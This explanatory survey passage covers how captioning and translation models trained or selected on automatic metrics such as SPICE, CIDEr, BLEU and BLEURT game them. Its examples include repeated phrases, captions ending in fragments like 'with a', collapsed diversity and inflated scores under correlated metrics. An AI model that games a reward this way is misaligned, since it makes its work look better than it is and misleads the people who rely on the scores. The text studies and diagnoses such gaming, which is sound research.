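SPICE, which Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, introduced, compares what captions assert. A parser turns a caption into a set of objects, attributes and relations, called tuples. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" yields six: girl, court, girl–young, girl–standing, court–tennis and girl–on top of–court. The parser does the same for the references and merges their tuples into one set. If $T(c)$ is the caption's set, $T(S)$ the references' set and $m$ the number of matches, with synonyms allowed, the score is F1:

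$$\text{SPICE} = \frac{2m}{|T(c)|+|T(S)|}$$

Because the tuples form a set, a caption that mentions a bus three times scores the same as one that mentions it once. Grammar affects the score only when it changes the tuples the parser extracts. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that SPICE neglects fluency and assumes well-formed captions.

SPICE also favours long captions, because the merged references contain more content than a single sentence can cover. As with ROUGE, adding material raises an F1 score whenever the share of it that matches the references exceeds half the current score. *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning* (Luo and Shakhnarovich, 2020) compared eight captioning models on single captions, and their SPICE scores were between 0.19 and 0.23. At that level, extra tuples raise the score if a little over one in ten matches.

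CIDEr, from Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, counts shared n-grams of one to four words and weights them by rarity. The weight of n-gram $k$ in a caption is

$$g_k = (\text{share of the caption's n-grams that are } k)\times\log\frac{\text{number of images}}{\text{number of images with } k \text{ in a reference}}$$

In a set of 5,000 images, a phrase found in the references of 2,500 has a rarity factor of $\log 2$, or 0.69, and a phrase found in those of five has $\log 1000$, or 6.9. CIDEr treats the weights as a vector, takes the cosine between the caption's vector and each reference's, and averages over the references and the four lengths. Most researchers use a variant, CIDEr-D, which Vedantam and colleagues designed to resist gaming. Like BLEU, it limits the credit for repeated n-grams, and it multiplies each comparison by a length penalty:

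$$e^{-(l_c-l_s)^2/(2\sigma^2)},\qquad \sigma=6$$

where $l_c$ and $l_s$ are the lengths of the caption and the reference. The weighting leaves a gap, since words that occur in almost every caption carry almost no weight, whether or not they make sense where they stand.

*Describing like Humans* (Wang and Chan, 2019) scored variations on one reference caption, "a group of people are playing football on a grass covered field". CIDEr is scaled here so that 1 is a perfect score.

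| Caption | SPICE | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| "some guys are playing football on a grassy ground" | 0.133 | 0.441 |
| "a couple of boys are playing soccer on a grass covered field" | 0.333 | 0.261 |
| "a group of people are watching TV" | 0.429 | 0.072 |

The only false caption has the highest SPICE score, presumably because it repeats the group of people and adds little else that could fail to match. It has the lowest CIDEr score by a wide margin. The two metrics make different mistakes, so there was reason to think combining them would help.

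### Training on SPICE alone, and with CIDEr added

SPICE looked like the better metric on existing captions. Anderson and colleagues used each metric to score the 15 entries to a 2015 captioning contest, along with human captions, and compared the scores with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human's. SPICE had a correlation of 0.88 with that share, and CIDEr had 0.43. None of the entries could have been trained on SPICE, because it did not yet exist.

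Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, then used it as a reward. They argued that captions people consider good should score high on a metric, and that captions that score high should be good. Correlating scores with human judgments of existing captions tests the first condition. Training against the metric tests the second, because it produces high-scoring captions that no earlier system would have written.

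SPICE failed that test. For a picture of a fire engine, the SPICE-trained model's caption begins "a red double decker bus on a city street", repeats "with a bus on the street", and stops at "in front of a bus on". Ten of its 29 pairs of adjacent words repeat an earlier pair, a repetition rate of 0.34. The model trained on SPICE plus CIDEr wrote "a red fire truck is on a city street", which repeats no pairs. All four SPICE-trained captions printed in the paper were cut off, unfinished, at the test-time limit of 30 words.

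Unlike the self-critical training that produced the truncated ROUGE summaries, this method gives each word its own credit by completing the caption several times from that word onwards and averaging the rewards. Crediting words individually didn't prevent the repetition, which suggests that the reward itself caused it. Repeating "bus" and "street" doesn't lower the score for objects, and it gives the caption another chance to match a relation.

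Liu and colleagues left the SPICE-only model out of their human study, so the case against it rests on sample captions and their own description. They did test the combined reward, which they named SPIDEr, against a weighted sum of the four standard metrics (BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE). METEOR is an overlap metric that also accepts synonyms and word stems. The COCO server scored the captions:

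| Reward | CIDEr-D | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood training) | 0.947 | 0.251 | 0.531 | 0.294 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.966 | 0.249 | 0.550 | 0.346 |
| CIDEr | 0.995 | 0.249 | 0.548 | 0.333 |
| Four standard metrics | 1.013 | 0.257 | 0.550 | 0.332 |
| SPIDEr | 1.000 | 0.251 | 0.544 | 0.322 |

The four-metric reward scores higher than SPIDEr in every column and on the three shorter versions of BLEU. In the human study, three raters judged each caption for 492 random test pictures as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the majority decided the rating. SPIDEr's share of captions rated okay or better was about four percentage points higher (p = 0.014).

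The system that raters liked less scored higher on all seven standard metrics, but those metrics had all been part of its reward, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Both systems scored above likelihood training on CIDEr-D, ROUGE-L and BLEU. Raters also preferred both to likelihood training, so the human ratings show no divergence for either system relative to the base model. Raters found the likelihood-trained model's captions acceptable for only 38% of pictures, compared with 87% for captions written by people. The standard metrics did not correctly rank the two improved systems against each other.

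### Captions that break off

CIDEr became the usual reward because training on it seemed to improve every metric. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016), which introduced the self-critical method, reports that training on CIDEr raised CIDEr from 90.9 to 106.3 and also raised BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR. Training on METEOR raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9, but CIDEr fell from 90.9 to 80.5, and BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L also fell. Comparing overlap metrics can therefore expose some kinds of gaming, but it revealed no problem with training on CIDEr.

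*Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports that 46.4% of captions from a CIDEr-trained model ended in fragments such as "with a" or "on a". For a stronger model, which could attend to different parts of the picture, the figure was 43.7%, rising to 72.7% on the COCO test server. One such caption, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", scored 160.1. Neither model produced such endings before CIDEr training.

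*A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (2021) attributes the endings to the metric's low weight for common phrases and its penalty for short captions. The length penalty was meant to stop gaming, but it can also reward adding a fragment to a short caption. A caption three words shorter than its reference keeps $e^{-9/72}$, or 88%, of its score. Adding "with a" leaves it one word short, and it keeps $e^{-1/72}$, or 99%. This raises the score by 12%, before counting any n-grams the fragment matches and the reduction from those it doesn't.

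To see how much the fragments contributed, Guo and colleagues cut them off and rescored the captions. They also trained a version that could choose a word only if it completed a four-word sequence common in human captions.

| Stronger model | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | METEOR | Broken endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 95.1 | 29.2 | 24.8 | 0% |
| CIDEr reward | 105.7 | 32.3 | 25.2 | 43.7% |
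| CIDEr reward, fragments removed | 100.8 | 30.8 | 24.1 | 0% |
| CIDEr reward with four-word rule | 102.0 | 30.2 | 25.6 | 0% |

Without the fragmentary endings, the captions lost nearly half of their CIDEr gain (4.9 of 10.6 points). METEOR fell below its starting value, so its apparent agreement with CIDEr had depended entirely on those endings. BLEU-4 also dropped when the captions became more grammatical. Both metrics share enough of CIDEr's error that reporting them alongside it does not reveal the fault.

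Volunteers then compared captions for 200 pictures. They preferred the version with the four-word rule 400 times and the ordinary CIDEr-trained version 251 times, with 349 ties, although the version with the rule scored 3.7 points lower on CIDEr. With a later version of the constraint, which used a neural language model, captions reached a CIDEr of 105.9 and had no broken endings, so a high score didn't require the fragments.

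A repetition rate computed within each caption would barely have changed, since a stray "on a" adds at most one repeated pair. Counting captions that end in a preposition or article reveals the problem immediately. The self-critical paper had already reported a partial fix, which was to treat the end-of-sentence marker as a word when computing CIDEr. Fragments such as "with a" appeared when the marker was left out. Including it helps because almost no reference caption contains "with a" followed by the marker.

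The length penalty causes more problems where reference lengths vary widely. A caption 12 words shorter than its reference keeps only $e^{-2}$, or 14%, of its score. *CIDEr-R* (2021) found that models trained on CIDEr-D with such data tend to repeat words to make captions longer. One Portuguese caption translates as "photo of a woman holding a book with books".

### Ten captions for one picture

CIDEr training also changes what a model writes when asked for several captions of the same picture. To measure this, Wang and Chan score every pair in a set of $m$ captions against each other with CIDEr and put the results in a matrix. If $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ are its eigenvalues, their measure, Self-CIDEr, is

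$$\text{div} = -\log_m r,\qquad r=\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\sum_{i=1}^m\sqrt{\lambda_i}}$$

Identical captions give one non-zero eigenvalue, so $r=1$ and diversity is 0. Captions with nothing in common give $m$ equal eigenvalues and a diversity of 1. If ten captions fall into $k$ equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated between groups, the score is $\log_{10}k$, so raising 10 to the power of the score gives a rough number of distinct captions. Crowd workers' ratings of diversity had a correlation of 0.62 with Self-CIDEr, slightly higher than the 0.59 for a measure based on self-BLEU.

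Wang and Chan mixed the likelihood loss and the CIDEr reward in different proportions. For one picture, of a woman playing a video game, ten random samples from each model gave these results:

| Training | Self-CIDEr | Distinct captions, roughly | Average CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.905 | 8.0 | 0.718 |
| CIDEr weight 5 | 0.808 | 6.4 | 0.944 |
| CIDEr weight 10 | 0.513 | 3.3 | 1.206 |
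| CIDEr weight 20 | 0.306 | 2.0 | 1.484 |
| CIDEr only | 0.273 | 1.9 | 1.296 |

The pattern held across the 5,000 test pictures. Wang and Chan say the CIDEr-trained model's captions for a given picture are almost always the same. Its vocabulary over the test set also shrank drastically.

Some of the lost diversity came from nonsensical captions. The likelihood-trained base model's samples for the video game picture include "a holds with nintendo wii controller in hand". Such captions raise its diversity score, so the later drop looks worse than it is.

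A low sampling temperature can also look like a collapse, because it makes a model favour its most probable words. When Luo and Shakhnarovich lowered the temperature of a likelihood-trained model from 1 to 0.33, without changing the model itself, its vocabulary fell from 4,875 words to 1,219 and METEOR rose from 0.214 to 0.266. A CIDEr-trained model already has sharper probabilities, so comparing it with a likelihood-trained model at the same temperature is not quite fair.

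They therefore compared likelihood-trained and CIDEr-trained models over a range of temperatures and several sampling methods. They also used AllSPICE, which pools the tuples from all the captions for a picture. A repeated caption does not change the score, a new correct detail can raise it, and a wrong detail lowers it. The CIDEr-trained model had the worse trade-off between diversity and accuracy in every setting. Raising the temperature made its captions more varied, but they lost more accuracy than the likelihood-trained model's captions did, because CIDEr training had removed good alternatives that sampling could not recover.

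### Why a consensus score narrows the output

Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr to measure consensus, which is how closely a caption matches the way most people describe the picture. In one of Wang and Chan's examples, a picture of a rainy street, three of the five human captions mention people with umbrellas, and the other two describe only a man looking out of a doorway or window.

Suppose people in general split 60 to 40 in this way. Suppose also that two captions of the same kind have a similarity of 0.5 and captions of different kinds have none. A caption about the umbrellas then scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 on average, and one about the man scores 0.20. A generator that reproduced the human mixture would average

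$$0.6\times0.30+0.4\times0.20=0.26$$

It can raise that to 0.30 by never mentioning the man without the umbrellas. Likelihood training discourages this, because its loss is lowest when the generator's probabilities match the mixture in the references. The CIDEr-trained model wrote "a group of people walking in the rain with umbrellas" all ten times, with a Self-CIDEr of exactly 0 and a CIDEr of 1.477.

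That caption is fluent and, judging by the human descriptions, accurate. If the model would write the same sentence again, that does no harm to someone who needs only one description of the picture, such as a blind person browsing a social network. Such a user may want the typical caption. The people who wrote references for the CIDEr study were told to give descriptions that others would also be likely to give.

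Diversity collapse isn't enough by itself to tell whether a scorer is being gamed, because hard optimisation against any fixed scorer tends to cause it unless something in the training rewards variety. If $\pi(c)$ is the probability of caption $c$ and $R(c)$ is its score, the expected reward $\sum_c \pi(c)R(c)$ is highest when all the probability goes to the top-scoring caption, even if $R$ measures quality perfectly.

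Scores for single captions also improved while diversity fell. In Luo and Shakhnarovich's comparison, CIDEr training raised SPICE for all four model designs, with the largest increase from 0.208 to 0.230. For video captions, *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (2017) found that, of the standard metrics tried as rewards, CIDEr improved human evaluation results the most, though it also gave misleadingly high scores to some incorrect captions.

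The reply has limits. Vedantam and colleagues themselves noted that what people like often differs from what is most human-like, so the typical caption need not be the preferred one. Some uses, such as writing a paragraph about a picture, need several descriptions. Captions can also be accurate without becoming less varied. *Towards Diverse and Accurate Image Captions via Reinforcing Determinantal Point Process* (2019) added diversity to the training objective and reported high scores for both accuracy and diversity.

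Similar captions for different pictures are more worrying than similar samples for one picture, because a caption that would fit many pictures gives the reader little information about this one. The shrinking vocabulary that Wang and Chan reported is a sign of this problem. Guo and colleagues found another sign, which is that 59% of the CIDEr-trained model's captions were absent from the training data, compared with 78% under the four-word rule. Wang and Chan also added a reward for captions from which a second model could pick out the right picture. The vocabulary grew again, but when that reward had too much weight, the model began repeating distinctive words.

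### Scoring people with the same metric

If a consensus metric scores typical captions highest, it should undervalue human captions, because people describe pictures in many ways. Caglayan and colleagues found that a captioning model outscored people by more than ten points of BLEU, and that it also outscored them on four other metrics. They scored the model's and the people's captions against the same sets of references, each with one human caption left out, so neither had more chances to match. BERTScore, in the last row, compares words by their representations in a language model instead of their spelling.

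| COCO captions | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr-D | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| METEOR | 24.2 | 25.1 |
| ROUGE-L | 46.7 | 53.0 |
| BERTScore | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The model also scored higher than people on all five metrics for Chinese video captions. People scored higher on CIDEr-D and METEOR for English video captions, as they did for translations from Chinese.

Comparison with the human score is a useful check before and during training, and it needs only a dataset with two or more references per item. Once a model's score passes the human score, a further rise can no longer mean that its captions are becoming more like people's. Passing the human score doesn't prove gaming, because a typical caption can score above the human average without any gaming, as in the rainy street example. But further gains then need support from another kind of measure, preferably human ratings.

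A metric can rank human captions above machine captions and still fail as a reward. In the 2015 captioning contest, CIDEr placed human captions seventh and METEOR placed them fourth. SPICE was the only metric to rank them first, yet training on SPICE produced run-on captions, such as one about a bus on the street.

### CIDEr as a reward since 2025

Researchers still train on CIDEr. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (Liang, 2025) compares self-critical training with GRPO on a small captioning model, using CIDEr as the reward for both.

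| COCO test pictures | CIDEr | METEOR | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 84.3 | 23.7 | 16.4 |
| Self-critical training | 97.6 | 23.8 | 16.4 |
| GRPO | 100.0 | 24.4 | 17.1 |

Self-critical training raised CIDEr by 13.3 points and left SPICE unchanged, which meets the definition of divergence. On Flickr8k, a smaller dataset, CIDEr rose by 2.4 points while METEOR fell from 17.2 to 16.4 and SPICE from 10.9 to 10.6. GRPO raised all three metrics on both datasets. Liang attributes GRPO's advantage to comparing five captions at a time and to a penalty for moving away from the base model.

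By Caglayan and colleagues' figures, human captions for the same COCO test pictures score about 88 on Liang's scale. The comparison is rough because the captions from Liang's models were scored against five references and the human captions against four. Still, both kinds of training appear to have raised the model from below the human score to well above it, where CIDEr is least informative about quality. Liang also argues that GRPO makes captions more diverse, but doesn't report any diversity measurements, counts of broken endings or human ratings.

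*CCCaption* (2026) does not reward imitating references, on the grounds that they may be biased or incomplete. It rewards completeness, the share of facts in the image that the caption covers, and correctness, the share of facts in the caption that the image supports. These resemble the recall and precision in SPICE, but they are measured against the image instead of the references. This removes the incentive to give the most common description. But a list of facts does not record grammar, so the repeated phrases that SPICE failed to penalise are the first thing to look for in captions trained this way.

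## Translations trained or selected for BLEU

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a neural network that Google trained on a score much like BLEU and tested against older phrase-based systems. The training raised BLEU, but readers rated the translations about the same. The translations had no obvious errors like a caption ending in "with a".

BLEU makes a poor reward for single sentences, because a translation with no matching four-word run scores zero. Google's researchers used a variant they called GLEU. It pools all runs of one to four words and takes the smaller of precision and recall. With $m$ matches, $h$ runs in the translation and $r$ in the reference, that comes to

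$$\text{GLEU} = \frac{m}{\max(h,\,r)}$$

Padding is less effective at raising BLEU than ROUGE. Once a translation is longer than its reference, extra runs of words raise BLEU only if they match the reference at a higher rate than the current score. To raise F1, the match rate only has to exceed half the current score.

The researchers first trained the network on likelihood until it stopped improving, then switched to reinforcement learning with a small likelihood term left in. For English to French, this raised a single model's BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German, BLEU fell from 24.67 to 24.60.

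People fluent in both languages then rated French translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Each neural system in this comparison combined eight models.

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

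Google's researchers suggested three reasons for the flat rating. The sample was small, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too slight for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what people value in a translation.

The table allows a rough check on the first two. From the phrase-based system to the first neural one, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and ratings rose by 0.59. At that rate, another 0.81 points of BLEU should raise ratings by 0.14. If the two neural systems' ratings of the same sentence typically differed by about a point, the standard error over 500 sentences would be $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045, and a rise of 0.14 would probably have shown up. But the rate comes from comparing two very different kinds of system, so it may not apply to a small change within one of them.

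Adjusting the decoder, the part of Google's system that searches for the best translation, also produced some of the BLEU gain that came from reinforcement learning. The decoder has two adjustments that stop it from favouring short outputs and skipping parts of the source. Without them, reinforcement learning raised BLEU on the development set from 30.3 to 32.0. With the best settings for each model, it raised BLEU from 31.4 to 32.2, about half as much.

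The ratings show no decline in translation quality, but the researchers left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data because they doubted that it improved anything except BLEU. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that later teams found it hard to improve stronger systems with reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding every word equally

If BLEU rises but people see no improvement, the generator may have exploited BLEU, but the reward may also have had little to do with the gain. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested the second possibility on German to English translation. They used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes each sampled word more probable in proportion to its reward. With BLEU as the reward, the test score rose from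 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every sampled word a reward of 1, whether it was right or wrong, the score rose to 30.72.

A constant reward can still change a model. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the network gives one word a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. If it samples the first, the update widens the gap between their underlying scores by $0.4\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate; if it samples the second, the update narrows the gap by $1.6\eta$. The average change is zero, since $0.8\times0.4 = 0.2\times1.6$. But four updates out of five widen the gap, and training rarely returns to the same point in the same sentence more than a few times, so most of the network's choices become sharper. After training with the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the next-word probabilities had fallen from 3.45 to 2.82.

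Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. In their simulations, REINFORCE could make the correct word the network's first choice within 100,000 steps only if that word started as its second choice. In the real system, when the first choice was wrong, the correct word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

Choshen and colleagues believe that the gains in their translation experiments came from side effects such as peakiness (sharper probabilities) rather than the reward. The weak part of the argument is the link from sharper probabilities to higher BLEU. Sharpening every choice equally would leave the most probable word at each step unchanged, so something else must alter the translations.

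Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) got a different result in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They started from two German-to-English models, one already trained on the dataset used for the reinforcement learning and the other trained on a different kind of text.

| Further training | BLEU, familiar text | BLEU, new kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
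| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Five samples compared with each other | 34.68 | 27.08 |

The constant reward did not improve BLEU in either case. On the new kind of text, it made the probabilities more peaked than any other method in the table did, so it is hard to attribute the gains to peakiness. Subtracting the running average helped because it let the model move away from bad samples as well as towards good ones. The model had little left to learn on familiar text, which Kiegeland and Kreutzer think may be why a constant reward had looked as good as a real one.

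So the reward can matter a great deal. But both papers measure success in BLEU, which was also the reward, and neither includes human judgements of the translations. Readers may well notice a gain of almost seven points on unfamiliar text, but they may not notice a gain of 0.4. Training with a constant reward, like the random rewards tried on the summarisers, is an easy way to check whether the smaller gain depends on the reward. The same run also helps interpret a loss of diversity, since sharper probabilities make samples more alike even when there is no metric to exploit.

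### Translations that were too short, then far too long

Phrase-based systems provide a more dramatic example, in which the symptom is the length of the translations. These systems score each candidate translation with a weighted sum of features, and researchers used to tune the weights for BLEU. One tuning method, pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO), compares two candidates for the same sentence and adjusts the weights so that the one with the higher BLEU also gets the higher sum. To avoid zero scores on single sentences, PRO uses BLEU+1, which adds one to both the number of matches and the total in each precision.

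Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, traced PRO's persistently short translations partly to the one that BLEU+1 adds to its match counts. An extra match implies an extra word in the reference, but BLEU+1 leaves the brevity penalty unchanged. A nine-word translation of a ten-word reference therefore keeps $e^{1-10/9}$, or 89%, of its score, whereas it would keep only 80% if the reference were lengthened to eleven words. As a result, BLEU+1 penalized short translations too little. Scoring sentences one at a time made this worse, because a long translation of one sentence could not offset a short translation of another. Tuning on BLEU for the whole collection produced translations of the right length. The team's repairs to BLEU+1 raised ordinary BLEU by up to 0.65 points.

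Adding one matters less in a long sentence, so the team next tried tuning on the longer half of their sentences. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013) report in *A Tale about PRO and Monsters* that BLEU on the Arabic-to-English test set was then about three points lower than with two other tuning methods, and that PRO's candidate lists had filled with enormous translations, which the team called monsters. The table tracks the pairs that PRO learned from.

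| Round of tuning | Words in better candidate | Words in worse candidate | BLEU+1 of worse candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.2 | 44.6 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 46.4 | 70.5 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 46.4 | 261.0 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 47.9 | 229.0 | 2.8 |

In the first round, the better candidates happened to be slightly longer than the worse ones, so PRO adjusted the weights to favour length. The next candidates were much too long. Their low scores should have led PRO to correct the weights, but it keeps the candidates from all earlier rounds, and from each sentence's sampled pairs it learns from the 50 with the largest difference in BLEU+1. Pairs of a decent translation and a much too long one had huge differences, so they crowded out the rest. The system could not learn from them how to choose between two reasonable translations, and the weights swung from round to round. For a sentence about closing ranks and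 finding strength in unity, one candidate mentioned Pearl Harbor three times.

To find the cause, the team swapped the scoring rules of PRO and MIRA, another tuning method. MIRA with PRO's rule, sentence-level BLEU+1, reached 47.59 on the test set, almost the same as with its own rule. PRO with MIRA's rule fell to 21.35. The problem was therefore in how PRO picked its pairs. When the team discarded pairs that differed by more than five words, test BLEU rose from 44.70 to 48.09.

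The monsters scored terribly on the metric that PRO was supposed to raise, so they were not metric gaming. The short translations were closer to gaming, since they exploited a real imbalance in BLEU+1, but they would have been much harder to spot by eye. A sudden change in length is a good reason to check whether the optimised score rose with it.

### When BLEU falls and readers see little change

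A researcher who trains on another metric may use BLEU as the independent measure. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, trained on BLEURT, a neural network that predicts human ratings. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* reports that BLEURT and COMET correlate better with human judgement than BLEU does, which is a good reason to prefer BLEURT as a reward. For each sentence, Shu, Yoo and Ha's method takes ten candidates and widens the gap between the probabilities of the best and the worst.

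| Into English from | BLEURT, before and after | BLEU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.167 → 0.195 | 30.21 → 28.94 |
| Romanian | 0.069 → 0.077 | 34.11 → 34.17 |
| Russian | 0.086 → 0.155 | 34.20 → 33.07 |
| Japanese | 0.154 → 0.202 | 28.81 → 20.75 |

Three of the four pairs meet the definition of divergence, and the Japanese result looks alarming. Crowd workers compared translations from the trained and untrained models, 50 for each of the three languages other than Romanian, with three workers voting on each. Overall, the BLEURT-trained model's translations won on adequacy (whether the meaning is right) 24% of the time and lost 22%. They won and lost equally often on fluency. On coverage (how little was left out), they won 23% of the time and lost 17%.

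Shu and colleagues conclude that training on BLEURT improved adequacy and coverage, but the votes support this only weakly. Even on coverage, the trained model had roughly 34 wins and 26 losses, a gap that chance could easily produce. On adequacy for Japanese, it lost slightly more often than it won (29% to 26%). A model trained on a smoothed form of BLEU did better against the untrained model, winning on adequacy 26% of the time and losing 16%. The workers also judged each translation against the reference, since few could read the source.

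The votes are fairly strong evidence against damage as large as BLEU indicated. The eight-point drop is more than twice the gap between the phrase-based system and the first neural one in Google's comparison, yet the workers who compared the Japanese translations were almost evenly split.

Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations on which the two metrics strongly disagreed, with BLEURT well up and BLEU down. They judged 25 to be better than the untrained model's, ten about the same and five worse. In most of the better ones, the trained model chose words closer in meaning to the reference. For one Russian sentence, the reference translation contains "recent scientific achievements". The untrained model wrote "modern scientific breakthroughs" and the trained model wrote "the latest scientific breakthroughs". BLEU gives no credit for "latest" because the reference uses "recent".

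BLEURT also has faults. Shu and colleagues found that replacing one wrong surname with another could change the score considerably, even though the translations were otherwise equally good. A generator trained on BLEURT for longer might learn to exploit such differences to raise its score without translating better.

### How minimum Bayes risk decoding picks a translation

The remaining evidence comes from selecting translations, mostly by minimum Bayes risk decoding (MBR), which scores each sampled translation against the others and returns the one with the highest average score.

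Suppose the samples are A, "the meeting was postponed", B, "the meeting was delayed", C, "the meeting got cancelled", and D, "they postponed the meeting". The metric is the share of words two samples have in common, and each sample is compared only with the others.

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.75 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
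| D | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 0.58 |

A wins because three of the four samples agree that the meeting will happen later, and A shares the most words with the rest. If the source actually meant "cancelled", the procedure would discard the only correct translation, because it relies only on what the samples have in common. The result also depends on the metric. A metric that treated "postponed" and "delayed" as equivalent would move B up, and one with an odd bias, such as toward a certain sentence length, would apply that bias in every comparison.

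A simpler alternative is quality estimation (QE) decoding, which scores each sample against the source with a metric that needs no reference and outputs the sample with the highest score. For 128 samples, QE decoding computes 128 scores, while MBR computes about 16,000.

### Metrics with the same blind spots

Researchers who choose translations with one metric usually evaluate them with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether using a different metric is enough to avoid bias. They drew 128 samples for each source sentence, chose among them by MBR or QE decoding with a range of metrics, and compared the metrics' scores with human ratings. Neural metrics overestimated the quality of translations chosen with the same metric, as expected, but also of translations chosen with other neural metrics. Scores on related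 metrics rose together, while scores on word-overlap metrics fell.

The size of this effect depends on how far the metrics' errors are correlated. As before, let the selecting metric be $M=Q+E$ and the checking metric $M'=Q+E'$. Let quality vary among the samples with variance $\sigma_Q^2$, let both errors have variance $\sigma_E^2$ and correlation $\rho$, and assume that everything follows a normal distribution. Picking the best of $N$ samples by $M$ then produces average gains of

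$$\Delta M = s\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_M},\qquad \Delta M' = s\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2+\rho\,\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_M},\qquad \Delta Q = s\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_M}$$

where $\sigma_M=\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}$ and $s$ is how many standard deviations the best of $N$ lies above the mean, about 2.6 for 128 samples. If both variances are 1, quality rises by 1.8 and the selecting metric by 3.7. A checking metric with unrelated errors rises by 1.8, which is exactly right. With an error correlation of 0.5 it rises by 2.8, and overstates the improvement by half.

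In this example, both metrics correctly show an improvement but inflate its size. This becomes a serious problem when researchers compare two systems and only one used a neural metric for selection, because the inflation can be larger than the difference between the systems.

The formula for $\Delta M'$ also allows the checking metric to fall while quality rises, but only if $\rho$ is negative and the errors are large enough to outweigh the variation in quality. This may happen when BLEU is used to check a neural metric, because selecting translations with a metric that rewards good paraphrases will often favor wording that gets a lower BLEU score. Neither kind of metric is a neutral check on the other, which is why Kovacs and colleagues needed human ratings.

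Their remedy is to choose with an ensemble of metrics instead of one. Because metrics use different scales, it is easier to combine the ranks that they give each candidate than the raw scores. Human raters preferred the results to those of MBR with a single metric. Averaging $K$ metrics leaves an error variance of

$$\sigma_E^2\left(\frac1K+\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\rho\right)$$

Averaging five metrics whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 lowers the error variance from 1 to 0.6, and the gain in quality from 128 samples rises from 1.8 to about 2.1. If the errors were unrelated, the gain would be 2.4. Adding more metrics of the same family soon stops helping because their shared error doesn't average out. An ensemble also uses up metrics that could have served as independent measures.

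### Five selection metrics compared

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, ran MBR with each of five metrics on the same task and scored the results with all five. They also scored the results with a sixth metric, COMETKiwi, which needs no reference and was not used for selection. A small multilingual model produced 256 candidate German translations of each English sentence, and another 256 samples served as the stand-in references. The table gives the change in each score relative to the model's output without MBR.

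| Selected by | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | BERTScore | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| chrF | +0.1 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| BLEURT | −1.4 | −0.1 | +7.4 | +2.0 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| COMET | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3.3 | +8.0 | +0.9 | +4.9 |
| BERTScore | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 | −0.1 |

Each of the five metrics rose most when it was used to select the translations. COMETKiwi scores rose by 4.9 when COMET was used for selection and by 1.2 when BLEURT was used, but fell when BLEU was used. COMET and COMETKiwi belong to the same family, so, based on the evidence from Kovacs and colleagues, someone who used COMETKiwi to check translations selected with COMET would probably overestimate their quality. We can't tell by how much from these figures, because nobody rated the translations.

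The paper describes overfitting to the metric as universal. The table supports this in the sense that each metric gains more when it is used to select translations than when another metric is used. This is expected whenever a metric has any error, and it doesn't mean that the translations got worse. When chrF was the selector, all six scores went up.

MBR can also lower the metric it selects by. With four stand-in references instead of 256, selecting by BLEU lowered BLEU against the real references by 1.7 points. MBR maximises agreement with the model's own samples, and four samples are a poor substitute for a human translation.

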